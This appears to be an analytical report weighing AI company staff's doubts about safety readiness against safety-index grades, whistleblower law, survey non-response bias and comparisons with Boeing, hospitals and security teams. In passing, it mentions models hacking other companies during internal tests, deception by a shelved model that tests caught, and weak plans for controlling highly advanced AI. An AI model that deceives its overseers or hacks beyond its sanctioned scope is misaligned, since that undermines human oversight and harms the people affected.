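| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Testing for risks | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Plans for controlling highly advanced AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
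| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Openness | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Reviewers graded companies against fixed standards, so even the best company could get a low grade. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control highly advanced AI, and six of the nine failed. These grades fit what Hubinger and Marks say about missing methods. Companies did better at sharing information, perhaps because publishing a document is much easier than solving alignment.

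The index is a limited check on staff testimony because it relies mainly on public information, and the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves. The institute doesn't grade how well companies protect model weights because they rarely disclose enough, so the index can't show whether a company could stop a thief. The institute also admits that the index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure and which many departing employees complain about.

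Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all seven graded every area, so a small difference between two companies may mean little. The panel included Stuart Russell, who endorsed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2026 study based on interviews with AI researchers. Both know the field well, but they have also taken part in the debate themselves.

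The grades also aren't fully independent of staff complaints. The reviewers' evidence included investigative journalism and past whistleblowing cases, so insiders' accounts probably influenced some grades. Treating a low governance grade as separate evidence for a complaint that influenced it would count the complaint twice.

Finally, the grades only use evidence up to June 3, 2026. They leave out the Hugging Face breach, the shelved model and Anthropic's training delay, which are some of the worst and best evidence about the companies' conduct this year.

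### How well the reasons hold up

| Reason staff give | Support | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition leaves too little time for testing | Testers told the Financial Times and Axios that they had days instead of months or weeks; Amodei concedes that racing adds to the risk | Automation may explain part of the change; OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview |
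| Safety teams lack resources | Leike, Saunders and Fortune's sources all described shortages on OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI's promise was ambiguous; both companies reportedly moved resources to safety in 2026, but the amounts are unclear |
| Rules give way under pressure | Four companies weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone, according to the Future of Life Institute | Frameworks now cover more risks; Anthropic delayed training without an apparent obligation to |
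| Models run inside companies without enough safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted this about tests in which their models hacked other companies | Some tests require switching safeguards off; OpenAI has since tightened isolation; evidence about everyday use is thin |
| Nobody knows how to make very capable models safe | OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration and had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October | Existing tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deception; Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small |

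## Who speaks, who stays silent, and how that affects the evidence

Company records can confirm that a complaint has some basis, but they can't show how many staff share it. The people who complain in public are a small and unusual group. Some of their colleagues have the same doubts but keep quiet because they could lose money or their jobs if they spoke. Others don't have these doubts, and reporters have little reason to quote them.

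### OpenAI's exit contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a restrictive contract and giving up equity they had already earned. The contract would have barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, even over publicly known facts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April. He risked losing about $2 million, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth, and he helped expose the practice by writing about his decision on the forum LessWrong. After the press covered it, OpenAI apologised, promised to drop the terms from future contracts, and said it would release former staff from the old ones.

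According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, more than 500 former employees were bound by the terms, and only five of them had publicly confirmed their release. Those five confirmations are little help in estimating how many people are still bound, because most of those OpenAI released had no reason to announce it.

In July 2024 news broke that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. The agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Sam Altman on August 1 that they might be stifling legally protected disclosures. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and published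 its whistleblowing policy that October.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the *Right to Warn* letter, credited the company for the change but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*). The Institute for Law & AI notes that American law still generally lets companies write such contracts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against whistleblowers, but few people want to test that in court.

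Before May 2024, silence from OpenAI's former staff was almost no evidence that they were satisfied. Some of the later criticism may have come from people who had held the same views for years but could not voice them before.

### Trade secrets and fear of retaliation

Staff at every company still have to protect trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A security engineer who tells a reporter how someone could copy the model weights gets no such immunity and might also help a thief, so some of the silence is good security practice. These risks are probably one reason security staff are so rare among the public critics.

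Many staff fear milder consequences than a lawsuit. In interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable to ask. Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said managers would automatically find out if someone attended training on reporting concerns.

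AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign page that presents these findings, doesn't give the number of people interviewed. The interviews are good evidence that this fear exists at frontier companies, but not of how common it is.

Recent dismissals may have made the fear worse. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the dispute. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits investigating the Hugging Face breach, said the company gave no written reasons. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still reach because IT had never removed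 her old access.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. An OpenAI research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most OpenAI employees probably can't either. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong may avoid evaluators altogether. The researchers warned of this chilling effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them.

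Other cases are just as hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In a lawsuit filed in June, a former xAI engineer claims the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

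Speaking anonymously is safer than speaking openly, but sources can still be identified. AIWI's collection of cases includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out which employees could have known the details. A company is entitled to look for leaks, but a source who knows about such a tool has good reason to leave out dates, names and exact figures, which readers need to check the account.

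### Internal reporting channels

Most people with a concern try to raise it inside the company first. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that three-quarters of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards had done so. Outsiders therefore never see many of the doubts that staff report, and companies have published little about how they handle them.

OpenAI introduced a 24-hour phone line for anonymous reports in April 2024 and was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In November 2025, Anthropic and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they had policies but had not made them public. A month later, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would do the same. The nonprofit AIWI has campaigned for companies to publish these policies,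 and an AI company it has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

Whether a doubt about readiness counts as a concern can depend on how a policy is worded. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) defined AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies. If a tester thought a model was dangerous but that her employer had followed every rule, her concern didn't clearly fit that definition. OpenAI's current policy lists AI safety concerns separately from misconduct and has a separate procedure for them, which suggests that staff can now report a danger without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

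AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI's leaders detailed feedback on the old version, so it was partly judging how they responded to its own suggestions. Transformer had been more sceptical of the old policy, mainly because reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

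When AIWI compared six AI companies in 2025, none published figures on how many reports staff made or what happened to them, but 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published such statistics. If AI companies did the same for safety concerns, outsiders would get a rough count of the doubts that never reach a journalist. They would need to interpret a low number carefully, since it could mean either that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the reporting system.

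### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at the harm people outside AI have suffered for speaking up. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

Speaking up clearly harmed the careers of 13 of the 30 whistleblowers (43%), and counting the cases where the outcome was unclear raises that share to 57%. Speaking up made little or no difference to 23% to 40% of careers and helped 17% to 30%. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly.

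At least 43% of the people in the study had feared retaliation before they spoke up, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The study could not sample people who find a problem and say nothing, and fear is probably more common among them.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is also small and contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in exposing something. A dramatic dismissal can make a case famous, so the sample may exaggerate how often employers retaliate. But people who failed to get anyone's attention may have fared even worse.

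AI staff also face somewhat different risks. They may have far more money in shares to lose, but rival companies want their skills. Jan Leike and William Saunders criticised OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic. In AIWI's six named cases, from AI and large technology companies, three people founded organisations and one still works for the same employer. Another, Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases but remains unemployed.

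### What the law protects

For employees of frontier companies, the most important question about whistleblower law is whether it covers a warning about danger when nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, and the Institute for Law & AI describe the main laws and proposals:

| Law or proposal | Reports it protects | Does it cover danger when no law has been broken? |
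|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Violations of any law, reported to the government or inside the company | No |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier AI | Yes, but only for risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Only if the danger also involves a breach |
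| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill from May 2025 | AI risks and violations | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| June 2026 amendment to the US defence bill | Nearly the same as the Senate bill, but also for contractors | Yes, by the same standard |

The last two were still proposals in August 2026, as were the whistleblower protections in a broader draft law, the Great American AI Act. No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. New York and Illinois protect some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a law, but most frontier companies are headquartered in California.

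Suppose a tester in California believes that a new model could help someone kill 30 people. Her employer plans to release it, and has followed the law and its own safety framework. If she warned the government, neither of the California laws in the table would clearly protect her, though the Senate bill probably would.

Senate Bill 53 also covers fewer kinds of workers than an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

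The same law also makes safety frameworks binding on large developers, so reporting a breach of a framework now probably counts as reporting a breach of the law, and section 1102.5 protects staff who do that. But companies write the frameworks and can loosen them.

Staff in Europe would similarly have to link a danger to a duty under EU law. The EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI companies in November 2025.

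Section 1102.5 covers reports to the government or within the company, but much of the public evidence about readiness comes from posts on X, newspaper interviews and leaks. People who speak in these ways may be taking a larger legal risk than someone who files an official report. That makes them less likely to be speaking casually, but it also means more cautious colleagues are missing from the evidence.

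### Why public accounts may exaggerate doubt

Safety jobs attract people who already fear AI, so a safety team might call its employer unready however well the company had prepared. This is one reason to pay more attention to staff whose views changed on the job. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and that change is better evidence about the company than the same opinion from someone who held it before joining.

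Dissatisfied staff are also more likely to leave, and to talk when they do. Platformer describes a typical sequence in which a technology company sets up a team to work on a social problem, executives lose interest, the team's funding shrinks, and some of its members go to a reporter or sign an open letter. Safety teams that get the staff and computing power they want don't have this complaint to make.

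According to Transformer, whistleblowers usually go to the press only after raising their concerns informally and then through official channels. Reporters therefore hear mostly about complaints that companies failed to resolve, and less about cases where, for example, a tester asked for two more weeks and got them.

Journalists and campaigners then choose which accounts to publish. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six named and 16 anonymous. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. These counts also depend on how large each company is, how many reporters cover it and which cases AIWI considered important, so they can't show which company is least ready. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the details.

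Sources that seem separate can also come from the same few people. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article with Sayidali and Ganz. Koch and two co-authors also argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's October dismissals showed why companies can't be left to regulate themselves. Their strongest point is that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside evaluator. But their argument relies partly on the dismissed researchers' account, which OpenAI disputes.

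Some people who speak out have a grudge. Beri and Baker found signs of one in at least a third of their cases, though at least 87% of the whistleblowers also had moral reasons. A grudge is a good reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't make them false. A person whose project lost its funding may be angry because the company neglected something important.

### Why the people who remain may be more confident

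Selection can also hide doubt, because people who think building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone are unlikely to take a job helping to build it. Others join, become worried and leave. A survey of OpenAI's remaining AGI safety staff in August 2024 would have missed everyone who had resigned that year. Those who stay often own shares, which gives them a financial reason to believe the company is doing well.

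A simple example shows how the two effects can work at the same time. Imagine a company with 100 safety staff, 20 of whom seriously doubt that it is ready. Over a year, 30% of the doubters leave, compared with 10% of the others:

| | Doubters | Others | Share who doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Left during the year | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Still there | 14 | 72 | 16% |

A journalist who interviewed everyone who left would conclude that doubt was about twice as common as it had been, while a survey of current staff would find slightly less than the original share. The gap would grow if doubters who left were more willing to talk than the others who left. If half of those doubters spoke to the press but only one in eight of the other leavers did, three of every four people quoted would be doubters.

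Resignation posts therefore probably lean towards doubt, while companies' polls of their current staff may lean towards confidence. Nobody has measured how strong either effect is at a real AI company, so there is no reliable way to correct for them.

### How many doubters silence could hide

It is possible to calculate how much a survey's result could change if everyone had answered. Call the share of invited people who respond *r*, and the share of respondents who report a doubt *p*. The known doubters then make up *rp* of everyone invited. If nobody who stayed silent has the doubt, that is the true share. If everyone who stayed silent has it, the true share is higher by 1 − *r*. The truth must lie between:

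*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed to an interview, so *r* is about 14%. Of those 25, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so *p* is 80%. The other 157 people could have held any view:

- If none of the 157 agreed, the share would be 20 out of 182, or 11%.
- If all of them agreed, it would be 177 out of 182, or 97%.

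The 80% figure is therefore compatible with anything from a small minority to near unanimity.

Even this wide range applies only to the 182 people invited, not to company staff as a whole.

The width of the range is 1 − *r*, so it depends only on the response rate, not on the number of responses. O'Donovan and colleagues' 4,260 responses leave a range 96 percentage points wide, while GovAI's 51 leave one 45 points wide, because more than half of the people it invited replied.

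These are worst cases, and the extremes are usually implausible. Someone might reasonably assume that 40% to 80% of the 157 silent researchers shared the view, which would put the share among all 182 at 45% to 80%. But this narrower range depends on that assumption, which a sceptic could reject.

The calculation also assumes that people answer honestly. If frightened staff tell an interviewer that everything is fine, the true share of doubters could exceed the upper limit.

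### A survey that would narrow the range

A better survey would invite all of a company's safety and security staff and everyone who had left those teams in the previous two years. Including former staff would reduce the distortion from asking only those who stayed. An independent body would run the survey so that managers couldn't find out who had replied.

The survey would ask separately about know-how, people and time, rules, and theft, and let respondents say they don't know. It would also ask about events that someone could check, such as whether a launch date in the past year had cut short a test the respondent thought necessary. Asking respondents how worried they were about AI before they joined would help show whether the job changed their minds.

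The most useful addition would be a second round aimed at people who didn't respond. Suppose a company has 200 current and recent safety and security staff. In the first round, 120 respond and 48 of them say the company isn't ready. The true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 24% to 64%, depending on the views of the 80 who didn't respond.

The survey team now picks 40 of the 80 silent people at random and tries much harder to reach them, for example by offering confidential interviews during paid working hours. It reaches 36, and 18 of them say the company isn't ready. The share of the 40 who hold that view must be between 45% and 55%, depending on what the four who still haven't answered think. If the 40 are typical of all 80, the share for the whole group is between 42% and 46%. Because the 40 were picked at random, that range could be off by about four points in either direction,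 but the result is still far more precise than before.

For the most sensitive questions, the team could also protect people from being identified by their answers. Each respondent privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands on heads, and tells the truth if it lands on tails. Nobody who sees a "yes" can know whether the person meant it. The coin makes about half of respondents say "yes", so the team can still estimate the share whose true answer is "yes" by doubling the percentage of "yes" answers and subtracting 100. If 65% say "yes", the estimate is 30%.

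This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the coin flips alone would leave it uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The method would therefore be most useful for questions that frightened staff would otherwise refuse to answer or answer falsely, such as whether they could copy the company's model weights without anyone noticing.

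## How safety and security staff in other industries answer

Even a well-run survey of a company's safety and security staff is hard to interpret without comparable figures from other industries. A result of 45% calling the company unready would be alarming if the usual figure for such jobs were 10%, but unremarkable if it were 50%. No other industry is an exact match, but the most useful comparisons are probably with information security, hospitals and aircraft manufacturing.

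### Information security professionals

The best figures come from surveys by two professional bodies, ISC2 (2025) and ISACA (2025). ISC2 ran its survey online in May and June 2025, and Vigilance Security Magazine reports the main results. ISACA surveys security staff worldwide every year, and *Budgets, Staffing and Skills Fail to Keep Pace With Rising Cyber Threats* reports its results for Europe. Both bodies certify security staff, so they have some interest in showing that employers need more of them.

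Surveys by companies that sell security services deserve more caution. Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey* covers one by Sygnia, which helps clients respond to attacks.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | 16,029 security practitioners and decision-makers | Does your team have the resources to protect the organisation adequately? | 33% said no |
| ISACA, worldwide | Security professionals | Are you confident in your team's ability to respond to incidents? | 41% said yes |
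| ISACA, Europe | IT and security professionals | How confident are you that your organisation can detect attacks and respond effectively? | 38% were completely confident |
| Sygnia | More than 600 senior security decision-makers | Would your organisation be fully ready to act under pressure if a significant attack came tomorrow? | 73% said no |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

The results differ partly because the questions set different standards. A security manager might think her team can protect the company on a normal day but not call the company *fully* ready for a major attack. In the *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights* survey by PwC, which sells security advice, about half of respondents called their organisations "very capable" of withstanding attacks on particular weaknesses, but only 6% said so for every weakness listed.

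Sygnia also found that 99% of organisations had a formal plan for responding to attacks. A plan evidently does little to convince security staff that it will work, and safety frameworks may also do little to convince staff at AI companies.

If half the security staff at a frontier company doubted that it could handle a serious attack, the company would be fairly typical on these figures. But such doubts can be well founded even when they are common. Almost nine in ten of ISC2's respondents had experienced a significant security incident linked to a shortage of skills, and 76% of the organisations in Sygnia's survey had suffered an attack in the past year. Most firms can also recover from an attack, while an AI company can't get a stolen model back.

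### Managers and front-line staff in hospitals

Since 2004, US hospitals have used a standard staff survey from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *Surveys On Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (2024) includes responses from 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals.

According to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, 80% of respondents said that their supervisors, managers or clinical leaders considered staff suggestions about patient safety, dealt with concerns and didn't encourage shortcuts. But only 64% said that leaders treated staff who made mistakes fairly and helped them learn, and 55% said their workplace had enough staff for the workload.

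AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* explains that hospitals choose whether to submit their results, so these figures may be too favourable. Even so, almost half of respondents didn't think they had enough colleagues. In information security, ISACA reports that 55% of teams are understaffed. AI safety staff who say they need more people may be right, but staff in other industries often say the same.

Managers usually rate safety more highly than front-line staff in the same organisation do. There are several plausible explanations:

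- Managers mostly see policies, training records and summary statistics, while a nurse sees a colleague skip a check because the ward is busy.
- People soften bad news as they pass it up to their bosses.
- Managers are partly rating their own work.
- Front-line staff may not hear about problems that managers have already fixed.

Managers may be too optimistic because the bad news they hear has been softened, or staff may be too pessimistic because they haven't been told about fixes, so a gap between the two groups' answers doesn't show which group is right.

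Some evidence from AI companies fits the usual pattern, such as the complaint to Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But Samuel Marks had the impression that more senior employees at Anthropic tended to be more concerned. If he is right, that is unusual, although he was talking more about the dangers of AI than about how well Anthropic was handling them.

### Boeing's 2016 survey

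The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing employees approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. The law requires them to act independently of Boeing when they do this, but Boeing pays them. They are perhaps the closest equivalent in an older industry to the people who test models at AI companies.

In November 2016, more than 520 of these employees answered an internal Boeing survey. A whistleblower later gave the results to the US House Transportation Committee, which published them in its *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX. The survey found that 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure. Four in five of that group, or about 31% of all respondents, had encountered it in more than one situation. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working as both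 a company expert and a representative of the regulator.

The Wall Street Journal, in a report reposted on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*, added that 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported pressure. Still, more than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with it.

When the committee asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Both figures can be true, because employees can know how to report pressure and still experience it. An AI company could similarly answer a complaint about rushed testing by pointing out that all its staff know the whistleblowing policy.

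### What the survey did and did not predict

Boeing ran the survey while it was trying to get the 737 MAX certified. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS played a key role in both crashes. This flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The survey correctly identified a weakness in how Boeing checked its aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, investigations after the crashes found that delegated staff often felt pressure to approve tests or ignore possible problems. This pressure helped create safety risks that Boeing could have addressed while developing the MAX.

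But nobody could have used the survey to predict which aircraft would crash, or why. Bloomberg notes that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners and didn't focus on the MAX. Staff on much safer aircraft may have reported just as much pressure.

Some engineers had given a far more specific warning in June 2016, when they asked what would happen if a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS and whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. The House committee found that colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or didn't deal with them adequately.

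Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, also gave Boeing's leaders a detailed warning in summer 2018. He told them that exhausted staff were working too fast, and recommended stopping the production line. The committee took him very seriously but found no evidence that these problems contributed to either crash. His warning may well have been justified, but it concerned a different danger from the one that killed people. Likewise, a theft of model weights wouldn't confirm an alignment researcher's fears about loss of control.

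Safety staff can also miss a danger. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, a reprint of a 2022 Seattle Times article, points out that the Boeing engineers who assessed the MAX's safety failed to flag its fatal flaws. An engineer who felt no pressure could have made the same mistake.

### Better results before another accident

Boeing surveyed its delegated staff again in 2019 and 2022, inviting about 1,000 people each time. Aviation Week gives these results:

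| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 60% | 71% |
| Reported interference with their work | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Worried about retaliation for reporting it | 37.1% | 24.1% |

The surveys behind this apparent big improvement aren't fully comparable. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself but commissioned an outside firm, Integrity Lab, for the 2022 one. Integrity Lab worked with the FAA on the questions.

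There is also some doubt because not everyone responded. Depending on whether none or all of the nonrespondents had experienced interference, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 64% in 2019 and from 10% to 39% in 2022. These ranges overlap, so the responses alone can't prove that interference became less common, although it probably did. In a separate FAA survey in 2021, 35% of a sample of delegated staff raised concerns about their independence.

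Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who founded Integrity Lab, said that in similar surveys at any large multinational, about 20% of employees fear retaliation. By that standard, Boeing's 24% was only slightly high. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called Boeing's figure "a terrible result" and said nobody should fear retaliation. Soltes's comparison helps show whether Boeing was unusual, but Dostert is right that a normal level of fear can still be too high among people who certify aircraft.

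On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. In *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that Boeing's safety management system was inadequate during the two years before the accident, a period that includes the encouraging 2022 survey.

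That survey could have been accurate and still missed the problem, because it covered staff who did certification work for the FAA and its questions were mainly about interference.

### The 2024 expert panel

After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of safety at Boeing. Experts began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, from line workers to senior executives.

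They found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees didn't know about the company's safety programmes, and staff in all kinds of jobs doubted that the programmes would last. Some of the details match the usual explanations for such gaps. Boeing tracked how many people completed safety training, but not what they learned. Employees usually preferred to take concerns to their managers, who didn't consistently enter them into the company's safety system. Boeing also didn't consistently tell people what happened to their reports.

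Fear also discouraged employees from reporting problems. They doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's online reporting system, would keep them anonymous, and a manager who decided their pay and promotions could also investigate their reports. Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff to protect them from interference, and the experts thought this helped. But the company could still retaliate against them through salaries or furlough rankings.

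The experts relied mainly on qualitative methods, so they can't say what percentage of Boeing's staff held each view. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

The gap seems to have persisted. In June 2025, NTSB members said that everyone at Boeing needed to understand its safety plan as well as executives did, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that answers to every repeated question in the company's November 2025 culture survey were more positive than nine months earlier. These results are encouraging, but the 2022 results were too. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

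### How much weight doubts deserve

Boeing's 2016 survey is famous because two of the company's aircraft crashed. Congress rarely investigates companies where staff felt similar pressure and nothing went wrong, so selection bias can make staff doubts look like a better predictor of disaster than they are.

Imagine 100 companies that do dangerous work, five of which will have a serious failure in the next few years. Suppose staff surveys find a lot of doubt at four of those five, and also at 38 of the other 95:

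| | Serious failure | No serious failure | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of doubt | 4 | 38 | 9.5% |
| Little doubt | 1 | 57 | 1.7% |

In this example, a company with a lot of doubt is more than five times as likely to fail as one with little doubt, so a regulator should inspect it. But it still has about a 90% chance of avoiding a serious failure. Nobody knows the real figures for AI companies, and they could be much worse, but there too doubt can be a useful warning without proving that a company is unready.

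Specific doubts are usually more useful than general ones because a company can test them. Boeing could have tested the engineers' questions about MCAS in 2016, but the 39% figure could only have given it reason to look for a problem somewhere. William Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's access controls is useful for the same reason.

### Where AI companies differ

Aviation has a long record of closely investigated accidents, so people can check which past warnings were right. Frontier AI companies have only a few years of incidents and have published details of few of them. Some staff also fear a disaster unlike anything that has happened before. The fact that no such disaster has happened is therefore weak evidence that these staff are wrong, but it also means they have had little chance to find out how good their judgment is.

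Boeing's reviewers compared the company with standards that were already agreed. These were the safety manual of the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization, FAA rules, and a model of safety culture that NASA, the FAA and Boeing all used. AI companies each write their own safety frameworks, so testers at different companies have no common standard to judge them by, although security staff share RAND's scale.

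Boeing's delegated staff also have a legal status that AI testers generally lack. By 2022 each had a named contact at the FAA. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had unduly pressured such staff at a factory in South Carolina. By contrast, an AI company that presses a tester to finish before a launch may not be breaking any rule.

Even in an industry with a regulator, the regulator's own staff may doubt how it makes safety decisions. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its staff, and nearly half of respondents disagreed that the agency based safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure, according to World of Aviation.

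Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months, so a survey of AI staff could be out of date before anyone publishes it. Many doubts in older industries are about whether an employer is following methods known to work, whereas AI companies don't yet have reliable methods for making very capable models safe.
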